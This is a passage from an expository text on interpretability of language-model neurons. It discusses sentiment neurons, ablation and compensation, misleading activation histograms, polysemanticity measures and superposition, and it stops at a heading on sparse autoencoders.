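The best-known dispute about a two-peaked neuron concerns this kind of redundancy. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on over 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design. It read text one byte at a time and kept a running summary of it as 4,096 numbers, each held in one unit. The same questions arise about what these units represent, although they are not hidden units of an MLP.

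One unit seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple cutoff on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

Radford and colleagues inferred from this small difference that the unit represents almost all of the model's information about sentiment. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement of the work, made the same claim. But the two accuracies show only that the other units add little to what this one provides, not how much they could provide without it.

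*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by training new classifiers on all the units of the released model, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
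| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose very slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these did better on the Stanford reviews than the sentiment neuron alone. Plenty of information about sentiment exists outside the neuron, so the original claim was too strong.

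Their study removed the neuron from the input to a separate classifier and retrained that classifier, which could then rely on other units. A trained language model's weights don't adjust after an ablation, so this result doesn't show that the model itself could do without the neuron. They didn't hold the neuron at a fixed value inside the language model and measure how well the model predicted the next byte.

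Radford and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative about what the model uses. They fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. With the unit at 1, the published samples were mostly enthusiastic. With it at −1, all the samples contained complaints, but some, including one that begins "Great little item," also contained praise. They suggested that this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed samples but didn't report how often steering worked, so the experiment shows that the unit influences the model's output but not how reliably.

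*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment across a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes the output. Transformers may therefore not represent sentiment in a single neuron.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can understate a neuron's role even if the neuron has no duplicate, because other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

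Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a reaction to the ablation. In their account, some later components always oppose the signal from an important neuron, and the opposition shrinks when the signal does. They call these components counterweights and describe each one's contribution to the output as a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the dose applied to the important neuron and γ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose that a neuron directly contributes 4 to the model's preference for the right answer and that a counterweight with γ = −1 subtracts 1. Fixing the neuron at the midpoint (λ = 0) removes both contributions. The preference falls by 3, and a researcher who looked only at this total would underestimate the neuron's direct effect.

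A backup that switched on only after damage would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses and predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. They had selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for a French neuron.

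The same experiments are a recent example of single neurons with very large effects. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false, and used only pairs of opposite statements that the models had judged correctly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving one neuron the value it had on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53%. In the other three models, doing this to two neurons reduced it by 54% to 57%. The researchers first noticed these neurons because their values separated true statements from false ones especially sharply.

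These percentages are not comparable with the 0.2% for French in Pythia 6.9B. They measure the difference between two answers on a narrow task, while the French figure is an average over every token of ordinary text. The intervention here was also stronger, because it reversed the neuron's signal instead of removing it. If the preference changes linearly with the neuron's activation, fixing the Llama neuron at the midpoint would reduce the preference by about 26%.

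Even if ablating the neuron has a large effect on text with the supposed feature, the neuron may also represent a second feature. Ablation can help reveal one if the researcher fixes the neuron at its "off" level on text without the supposed feature. The neuron is already near that level on most of these tokens, so the ablation changes almost nothing. If the loss changes sharply on a token, the neuron was active there for some other reason and the model used that activation.

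## How can two clean peaks mislead?

One strong on-or-off feature should give a neuron two activation peaks, but several features can too. Even a labelled histogram with almost no overlap can mislead, usually because the researcher compared text containing the supposed feature with too narrow a range of other text.

### Two features under one peak

Suppose that a neuron responds to French text and to chess notation. Each makes up 0.5% of tokens, they never occur together, and each raises the pre-activation by 6σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's values on all other text. If we measure from the lower mean in units of σ, the pre-activations follow

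$$z \sim 0.99\,N(0,1) + 0.005\,N(6,1) + 0.005\,N(6,1) = 0.99\,N(0,1) + 0.01\,N(6,1)$$

A neuron with a single feature on 1% of tokens has the same distribution, so the two neurons have the same dip, bimodality coefficient and mixture fit. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, because they differ only in which tokens lie under the upper peak, which a histogram doesn't show.

Two equally common features share one upper peak even when their contributions differ by as much as 2σ. At that difference, the upper group's standard deviation is about 1.4 times the lower group's. A wider upper group can therefore be a sign of two features, but a single feature that affects the neuron more on some tokens than on others would also widen it.

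A labelled histogram for French may not reveal the chess notation either. In a sample of 10,000 French tokens and 10,000 tokens of ordinary text in other languages, only about 50 of the non-French tokens are chess notation. With a cutoff 3σ above the lower mean, precision for French is therefore 99.4% and F1 is 99.6%. In ordinary text, the same cutoff would give a precision of only 44%, and no cutoff would raise it above 50%.

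The remedy is to run the neuron on ordinary text, choose tokens above the cutoff at random and read them in context. With the cutoff at 4σ, about half of those tokens would be chess notation, and the chance that ten random ones include none is about one in a thousand. If the second feature accounts for a share *s* of the tokens above the cutoff, reading about 3/*s* of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example, which means 60 tokens for a share of 5% and 300 for a share of 1%. The tokens should come from different documents, since a single French novel could otherwise supply most of them.

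### Compound words

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases. They chose 21 phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose words mean something quite different together than apart. They compared each phrase with others that share just one of its words, in the same position. For "prime factors", the comparison phrases were "prime" followed by another word and "factors" preceded by another word.

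For each phrase, many single neurons separated it almost perfectly from the comparison phrases. But on a much wider range of text, each of these neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One of them, 70M.L1.N111 (neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model), responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

The original comparison was sensible because it ruled out neurons that simply detect the word "prime" or the word "factors". But it covered only a tiny part of what the neuron might respond to. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, and only about 100,000 of them have the same first or second token as a given pair. There was one warning sign in the probe results, where all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

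A common way to check such a neuron is to look at its strongest activations in a large collection of text, but this can be just as misleading. Gurnee and colleagues first examined 70M.L1.N111 on 300 million tokens. In a separate run on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might have concluded that the neuron detects part of a German word, and would have missed the English phrases.

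The top 20 tokens out of 10 billion mainly show which feature produces the most extreme values. Suppose that French appears on 0.5% of tokens and raises a neuron's activation by 6σ, while a rare string appears on one token in a million and raises it by 10σ. A sample of 10 billion tokens would contain 50 million French tokens and only 10,000 with the string, but the string would account for practically all of the top 20. Examples drawn from every level of activation show much better what usually activates the neuron.

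### A neuron for titles

Even when the comparison text contains the neuron's other inputs, they may be too rare to see. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. When they plotted raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and inspection showed that the rest were section titles.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that paper titles make up 0.1% of tokens and section titles 0.15%, and that the neuron is on for all of these and off for everything else. In a sample that is half paper-title tokens and half other tokens, section titles make up only about 0.15% of the second half, so precision is above 99.8%. But in ordinary text, only 40% of the tokens that turn the neuron on belong to paper titles.

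Histograms often hide such errors because analysts scale the two curves to the same area. The section titles then form a bump containing 0.15% of the non-title curve, next to an upper peak that contains the whole title curve. Raw counts in natural proportions would show that the bump is larger than the title peak. The analyst could also add likely alternatives, such as section titles and figure captions, to the comparison text as separate categories.

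### Different patterns in different datasets

The best-known warning about dataset dependence is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random selection of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768-number vector for a special token that BERT places at the start.

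Unit 221, one of these 768, had its highest values in the Quora dataset on questions about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a simple and convincing label for the unit.

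To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for some unit or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so the annotators were not just imagining the patterns. However, the patterns were just as common for random directions as for single units.

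Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentence vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, so the furthest sentences in each dataset come from a different cluster. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some found patterns far more readily than others.

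Despite the illusion, some directions in BERT may still have a stable meaning. The researchers also checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's value increased. Within a single dataset, this was true for 23% to 30% of the word-unit pairs tested, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is far above the chance level for four datasets but much lower than any single dataset would suggest.

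The result applies less directly to MLP neurons because the 768 units are coordinates of a layer's output. That output has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect single units to do better than random directions. The study also looked at top sentences and didn't require the units to have two peaks.

Two peaks provide a check that the BERT units lacked. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, a BERT unit's top ten values in one dataset were all lower than its top ten in the other. For a two-peaked neuron, an analyst can compare the top values in each dataset with the upper peak. If the strongest examples from a set of novels have values near the lower peak, the neuron is off throughout the novels, and a pattern among those examples is no evidence of a second feature. If they reach the upper peak and have nothing to do with French, they count against the French reading.

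Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a reading on several datasets. It also helps to use random sentences and random directions as baselines, as they did, to see how often annotators would find a pattern anyway.

### Rare second features

Testing on more text makes a second feature easier to find, but only down to a certain frequency. If a feature appears on a share *q* of tokens, the chance that *n* independently chosen tokens include at least one example is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95%, we need

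$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

An analyst therefore needs about 3 million independent tokens to find a feature that occurs on one token in a million. If the analyst checks that many and finds no second feature, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about one in a million.

Tokens from the same document are far from independent. If a feature always appears in runs of 100 tokens, as chess notation might, it has only one separate occurrence for every 100 tokens it appears on.

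| Frequency of the second feature | Tokens needed if occurrences are independent | Tokens needed if it comes in runs of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 300 million |
| One in 100 million | 300 million | 30 billion |

These figures only cover whether the sample contains the second feature, and somebody still has to notice it. If French makes up 1% of the text, 3 million tokens include about 30,000 French tokens with high activations and perhaps three with the second feature. Someone who read a few hundred random examples from the upper peak would almost certainly miss those three.

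Removing the French text first makes the search manageable. If the remaining values follow a bell curve, fewer than one of the 3 million tokens should lie more than 5σ above the lower mean by chance. A feature that raises the neuron's activation by 6σ would push it past that level 84% of the time. In practice more tokens would pass it, because real distributions have heavier tails and a French neuron may also respond to French names in English text, but an analyst could still read them all.

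If the neuron also had a feature that was active on one token in a million, the claim that it has exactly one feature would be false. This would hardly affect predictions of when the neuron is on, since French would still account for 99.99% of the activations.

### Are several levels several meanings?

In the cases so far, both features raise the neuron to about the same level. A neuron might instead have a different level for each kind of text, such as 3σ above the lower mean on Italian and 6σ on French. Researchers disagree about whether such a neuron has one meaning or several.

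Haider and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic, a label they give to any neuron whose values are among the largest in the layer for more than one category. They assign each category the range of values within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean, which covers about 98.8% of a bell curve.

The researchers tested the ranges by trying to make models fail on one category while still recognising the others. One method took the units with the largest values on the target category and set them to zero on every input. The other, range masking, set a unit to zero only when its value was in the target category's range. The table shows how far accuracy fell on news articles, in percentage points.

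| Model and method | Target category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, whole units | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-2, ranges only | 85 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, whole units | 93 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranges only | 94 | 48 |

Range masking did about the same damage to the target category and less to the others. Some of this advantage comes simply from leaving more values unchanged. A fairer comparison would be with a mask that sets the same number of values to zero at random. In Llama, range masking still severely damaged the other categories, which suggests that the ranges overlap a good deal.

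Their own overlap figures support this. When they compared the values for each pair of news categories in Llama, the overlap was below 25% in only 18% of comparisons and above 50% in 56%. For texts labelled by emotion, the figures were 4% and 76%. The ranges were often better separated in BERT and GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned. They acknowledge that the remaining overlap prevents ranges from fully separating the concepts.

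A related paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), draws the opposite conclusion about what to call such neurons. It argues that a neuron active for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its values for them are clearly distinct. Three people worked on both papers, which describe much the same facts but differ on what "monosemantic" should mean.

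Fereidouni and colleagues measure the separation with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the distributions of a neuron's values in *k* categories, *M* their average, and *H* the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

If the categories are equally common, the fraction under the root is the share of our uncertainty about the category that is removed by knowing the neuron's value. The score is 0 if the value gives no information about the category and 1 if we can always identify the category from it.

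In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the model's own units averaged scores between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, while the features of the best-scoring sparse autoencoder averaged between 0.45 and 0.71. The researchers interpret the higher scores as greater monosemanticity, but a few simple cases show that the score measures something else.

| What the neuron's values do | Score with 4 categories | Score with 14 categories |
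|---|---|---|
| Follow the same distribution in every category | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly separate one category from the rest | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Perfectly separate one half of the categories from the other | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Have a separate level for every category | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that perfectly detects exactly one of 14 categories scores 0.31, lower than the 0.41 average for Gemma's own units on the 14-category dataset. A neuron that perfectly detects French would score about 0 on four categories of English news, because it would be off for all of them.

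The researchers make one exception by giving a score of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to a single category. This rule helps sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most inputs, but can't help the model's own units, which are active on every input. Some of the difference between the two sets of scores may therefore come from this rule.

#### The case for each label

The best argument for calling a neuron with two well-separated peaks monosemantic is that polysemanticity is a problem mainly because it makes activations ambiguous. When a neuron responds to both French and chess notation, we may not be able to tell which one activated it. But if French always gives values around 6σ and chess always gives values around 3σ, we can tell from the value.

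Fereidouni and colleagues show that this information can be useful. They reduced each unit's value in proportion to the probability that it came from the target category. If a value was equally likely under two categories, the method halved it. On news articles, this lowered Gemma's accuracy by 36 percentage points for the target category and by less than one point for the others. Setting highly active units to zero instead lowered accuracy by 28 and 19 points, respectively. Across the models and datasets, higher separability scores also correlated with more selective removal by such partial methods (a correlation of 0.77).

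An investigator with labelled histograms can distinguish ranges of a neuron's values that the model may not use separately. The neuron's output weights are fixed, so a value of 6 has the same direct effect as a value of 3, but twice as large. A single later neuron can respond to everything above a threshold, but responding only to a middle range usually takes at least two neurons, one that switches on at the bottom of the range and one that cancels it at the top. Fereidouni and colleagues intervened just before the step that turns the final vector into predictions, after the last MLP neurons that could respond to a range. Their experiment therefore can't show that the model uses the ranges as separate signals.

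Haider and colleagues could also reply that clearly separated activation levels don't reduce the number of things a neuron responds to. If a neuron's activation changes with each of four topics, replacing it with a constant removes information about all four. This argument is stronger if "monosemantic" means responding to exactly one feature. By that definition, a neuron with separate levels for French and chess notation has two features, even if they are easy to tell apart.

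If a neuron's levels follow a meaningful order, it might be responding to a single graded property. For example, a neuron that is low on sports, higher on business and highest on technology might respond to how technical the text is. Some of Haider and colleagues' examples fit this reading. For one unit in Llama, articles with values near the middle of the technology range were about chips and processors, while those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. This is weak evidence, because a language model picked out the themes, and Haider and colleagues had told it which categories to choose from and where in the range each example lay. An analyst could test the graded reading by ranking new articles by how technical they are and checking whether the neuron's values follow the ranking within each topic.

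Both studies examine coordinates of a layer's output instead of MLP neurons, and both use a fixed set of labels. A unit with a well-separated activation level for each of four news topics could also respond to many things that never appear in the news.

### When several properties count as one feature

The title neuron responds to both paper titles and section titles, but few people would call it polysemantic, because "titles" is a natural description of both. The neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" has no such description. It is hard to distinguish these cases without relying on whether someone happens to know a suitable word.

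One test is whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new text. If the neuron responds to titles in general, it should also be on for newspaper headlines and chapter headings, but off for similar text that isn't a title, such as a sentence in capitals or the opening words of a paragraph. If the neuron is off for headlines, the description needs to be narrower, perhaps "titles in scientific papers". A list of unrelated phrases fails this test because it doesn't predict which other phrases will activate the neuron.

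A second test is whether the neuron improves the model's predictions in both contexts. The neuron's direct effect favours the same next tokens everywhere, which helps if the contexts call for similar predictions. But raising the probability of French words in the middle of a chess game is harmful, unless other parts of the model cancel the effect. If holding the neuron at its "off" level raises the loss on both paper titles and section titles, the model benefits from treating them alike. If it raises the loss on French but lowers it on chess notation, the response to chess is probably a side effect.

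This test isn't always conclusive, because one output vector can serve two purposes. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that are always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the probability of most words that begin with a capital letter, such as "Finally" and "However", and lower the probability of most lowercase words. But the lowercase words they promote most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help to complete web addresses. The two uses have little in common apart from the full stop. "Full stop" might be a single feature with two consequences, or the neuron might combine two features that involve the same character. The neuron's values on other full stops, such as those in decimal numbers and abbreviations, would help to distinguish these cases.

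A model can also split one human category across several neurons, as it might with words in capitals. If a group of neurons detects athletes well but no single neuron does, the group may consist of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together, since only one of these separate neurons should be active for each athlete. The check doesn't work for a category such as living female footballers, because neurons for "living", "female" and "football" would all be active for the same names, much as several polysemantic neurons would be if they jointly represented one feature.

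The original claim that the title neuron detects paper titles was wrong, since most of its activations came from something else. The neuron may still be monosemantic for titles, but that is a new claim, and an analyst should test it on new text.

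## What can a single neuron tell us when features share neurons?

The neuron that activated on both "prime factors" and "International Coven" is hard to interpret alone, but it may make sense as part of a group. When a layer holds features in superposition, each feature has its own combination of neurons. Each neuron belongs to many combinations, so we can't tell from its activation alone which feature is present.

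### How a group can identify a phrase

Suppose neurons A, B and C each have an activation of 1 on ten phrases and 0 on all other text. All three activate on "social security", and no other phrase activates more than one of them.

| Phrase that ends at this token | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One of A's nine other phrases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of B's nine other phrases | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
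| One of C's nine other phrases | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the 28 phrases are equally common, only 10% of neuron A's activations come from "social security", but the three neurons' activations sum to 3 only for that phrase. A later neuron could add the three activations, subtract 2 and replace any negative result with zero, which gives 1 for "social security" and 0 for everything else.

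This arrangement lets a layer identify many more phrases than it has neurons. For example, 21 neurons can form 70 groups of three so that no two groups share more than one neuron, and each neuron then belongs to exactly ten groups. The 21 neurons can identify 70 phrases, each of which gives its own group a sum of 3 and every other group at most 1. With 2,048 neurons, the number in each layer of the smallest Pythia model, the limit is just under 700,000 phrases, and each neuron would respond to about 1,000 of them. Real activations are noisy, so a real layer could hold fewer.

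The scheme works only if no more than one phrase ends at each token. If three other phrases, one from each neuron's list, could be present at once, the sum could be 3 even without "social security".

Neuron A's histogram would show two perfectly separate peaks, but a complete description of the neuron is a list of ten unrelated phrases, and even that list leaves out that B and C help to identify "social security". Ablating A would be just as hard to interpret. If every phrase has its own group of three neurons, fixing A at zero lowers the sums for ten phrases from 3 to 2, which disturbs ten unrelated predictions.

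Features can also share a neuron without forming groups. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other directions in the residual stream indicate which kind of text the model is processing, so later layers can distinguish which of the two features activated the neuron. An analyst could do the same, but would need information from outside the neuron.

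### "Social security" in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues found a real group of this kind in Pythia 1B. Three neurons in the same early layer usually activate more strongly on "social security" than on phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated inputs, some of which activate it even more strongly. No cutoff on a single neuron isolates the phrase, but the sum of the three activations separates it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. The researchers show similar examples for all 21 compound words they studied.

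The researchers believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Superposition means a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Three neurons and one phrase can't establish that by themselves, because nobody has counted the layer's features. The researchers argue that the number must be very large. GPT-3, for instance, has about 5 million neurons and can probably recall facts about more people than that.

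They also considered whether the features might lie along arbitrary directions, in which case the neuron axes would have no special role. To test this, they compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best directions from a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The neurons identified the compound words better. Usually between one and five neurons did notably better than the rest, which fits the idea of small groups.

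These results make superposition the most likely explanation, but they don't show that any later layer uses the sum. To test that, researchers could fix the three neurons at their "off" levels, separately and together, and measure how the model's predictions change after "social security".

### A signature in the weights

Finding groups one phrase at a time is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. They start with an idealised case in which *n* features, of which exactly one is present at a time, share a space of only two dimensions. Each feature is a point on a circle of radius α, and the points are evenly spaced. Each feature has a detector whose input weights are the coordinates of its point. When a feature is present, its own detector receives α², and the detectors for the two neighbouring features receive α² cos(2π/*n*). If the correct detector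 should output 1 and its neighbours 0, the bias *b* must satisfy

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) + b = 0$$

As more features share the circle, the points get closer together. The detectors then need larger weights to magnify the small differences between neighbouring points, and a more negative bias to cancel what the neighbours contribute.

| Features on the circle | Length of the input weight vector (α) | Bias | Product |
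|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 20 | 4.52 | −19.4 | −88 |

The researchers calculated this product for every neuron in all seven Pythia models and found that large weights with strongly negative biases were much more common in the early layers. They inferred that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. Most of the context neurons they found were in the middle layers, so a two-peaked neuron there is a better candidate for a single feature than one near the start of the model.

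We can infer much less from the signature about any particular neuron. In the circle example, each detector responds to only one feature, even though the detectors' inputs are crowded. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They expect the same pattern when features outnumber neurons, but call the evidence suggestive and note that something other than superposition might explain the weights.

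Negative biases are also common in neurons with clear meanings, such as the monosemantic neurons studied by Jermyn and colleagues and many universal neurons in GPT-2. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive when its input is weak, which is useful whether the neuron responds to one feature or many.

### Which features get their own neuron

Most of what we know about which features share space comes from toy models. The standard one, from Elhage and colleagues, squeezes a long list of feature values into a shorter vector and then tries to recover the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes it as

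$$\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{f}' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

where **f** is the list of feature values, **x** is the shorter vector, **f**′ is the attempted recovery, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* off the main diagonal show how much each feature interferes with the others.

A network like this doesn't have to represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a version in which all features are equally important. If the network represents no more features than the vector has dimensions, their directions can be at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Above that number the directions must overlap, and the network may still drop some features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented. Most features had a vector of length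 near 1 or near 0, meaning the network either represented the feature or largely ignored it.

These toy networks mostly store features that they receive as input, whereas an MLP layer also has to compute new ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers understand superposition less well when a layer computes features, where the nonlinear function adds further interference. We can therefore use the toy results as a guide to what we might find in neurons, but not to predict how many will be monosemantic.

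Four properties of a feature seem to matter most.

| Property | Own neuron more likely | Sharing more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Large effect on the loss | Small effect |
| Frequency | Common | Rare |
| Relation to other features | Often present together | Never present together |
| Values | Graded | On or off |

Importance here means how much the loss falls when the network represents the feature, so interference raises the loss more when it affects an important feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features got their own dimensions when importance varied a lot and the features were graded. They also observed clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. Finding many polysemantic neurons in a layer is therefore not a reason to rule out a French neuron there.

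Frequency matters because tokens with both features are the difficult ones, and two rare features seldom appear together. When both are present, the network has to distinguish their combined signal from one very strong feature. If two independent features are each present on 10% of tokens, exactly one is present on 18% of tokens and both on 1%. If each is present on 0.1% of tokens, exactly one is present on about 0.2% and both on one token in a million.

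Interference between features that share a neuron disappears if the features can never appear together, as with two different phrases that can't both end at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider short phrases such as "social security" unusually well suited to superposition.

Graded features have more difficulty sharing a neuron than on-or-off features do. Suppose a neuron responds to one feature with a weight of 1 and to another with a weight of 0.3. If both features are either on or off and never appear together, the neuron's value is 1 or 0.3 when one of them is present, and a cutoff at 0.6 separates them. If the first feature can also have a strength of 0.3, a value of 0.3 could come from a weak case of the first feature or a full-strength case of the second. Gurnee and colleagues report that the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which used graded features, rarely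 fitted more than five into two dimensions. Later work fitted many more on-or-off features into the same space, but those features were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

### Where French fits

French has some properties from each column of the table. It is important and fairly common. A text is usually either French or not, which would make sharing easy, but the evidence for French builds up over many words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore treat French as a graded probability, which would make sharing harder. They thought context features such as French might be important enough to each have a whole neuron.

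Languages also rarely appear together, which makes it easier for them to share a neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responded to a mixture of languages other than English. They considered this a natural use of superposition. The theory is consistent with both this neuron and the clean French neuron in Pythia, a much larger model, so we can't use the theory to predict which kind a new model will have.

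Even a feature important enough to have its own neuron may share it with other features. A rare feature that never appears in French text could share the French neuron without making the model's predictions much worse. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility.

### Sharing when there is no shortage of neurons

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

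If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, which gives a lower average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers tried to prevent superposition by training models with very few active neurons, in the extreme case only one at a time. This removed the superposition but didn't make the neurons cleanly interpretable. They concluded that training a language model to predict text will generally favour representing more features ambiguously over fewer features cleanly.

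Jermyn and colleagues found a more favourable case. They measured how monosemantic each neuron was with the ratio

$$r_i = \frac{\text{largest } a_{ij}}{\text{sum of all positive } a_{ij}}$$

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron *i* when feature *j* is present alone at full strength, and the maximum and the sum run over all the features. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on each of its ten phrases, so its ratio is 1/10, or 0.1. A neuron with an activation of 2 on French and 0.1 on each of four other features has a ratio of 2/2.4, or about 0.83. French activates this neuron 20 times as strongly as any other feature, but the ratio is still well below the 0.999 that Jermyn and colleagues generally required.

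The ratio doesn't depend on how common each feature is. A neuron that responds equally to French and to a string that occurs once in a million tokens scores 0.5, even though French accounts for nearly all of its activations. Computing the ratio also requires a complete list of features, which we have for a toy model but not for a language model.

By this measure, networks that performed equally well could differ greatly. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some networks became mostly polysemantic and others mostly monosemantic, but their losses were indistinguishable. Starting the biases at about −1 reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks. So whether a feature gets its own neuron can depend on how the network was trained, as well as on the feature.

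These networks had more neurons than features and were trained to minimise squared error, whereas language models are trained to predict tokens. Bricken and colleagues argue that squared error doesn't reward polysemantic neurons the way token prediction does. The result shows that giving each neuron a single feature needn't hurt performance when there are enough neurons, but language models probably don't have enough.

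### Superposition, unions and intersections

If one neuron predicts a feature poorly and several neurons together predict it well, superposition is only one possible explanation. The feature might instead be a union of narrower features, like "athlete", or an intersection of broader ones, like "living female footballer". Gurnee and colleagues call both cases "composition".

The three arrangements differ in what else activates each neuron and in how the neurons behave together.

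| | Superposition | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "social security" | Athletes | Living female footballers |
| Neurons active when the feature is present | The whole group | Usually one | The whole group |
| What else activates each neuron | Unrelated phrases | Little outside the category | Other people with the same property |
| One neuron alone | High recall, low precision | High precision, low recall | High recall, low precision |

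Precision and recall usually show when a feature is a union of narrower features that each have their own neuron. If athletes come equally from five sports and each sport has a perfect neuron, one neuron finds only 20% of the athletes but makes no false detections, and adding the others raises recall. By contrast, neuron A finds every occurrence of "social security" but has a precision of only 10%, and adding neurons B and C raises precision.

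An intersection follows the same pattern as superposition, so the analyst must also read each neuron's other activations. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia 6.9B for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A neuron for living people should activate on the names of living male singers, which is easy to test with new text. The analyst can't predict from Neuron A's list what else might activate it.

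In a union or an intersection, each neuron can still be monosemantic, and the analyst needs only a narrower or broader label to explain it. A better label won't help if the neurons are in superposition. These tests also assume that all the relevant neurons are in one layer, which Gurnee and colleagues think is unlikely in general.

### What sparse autoencoders add

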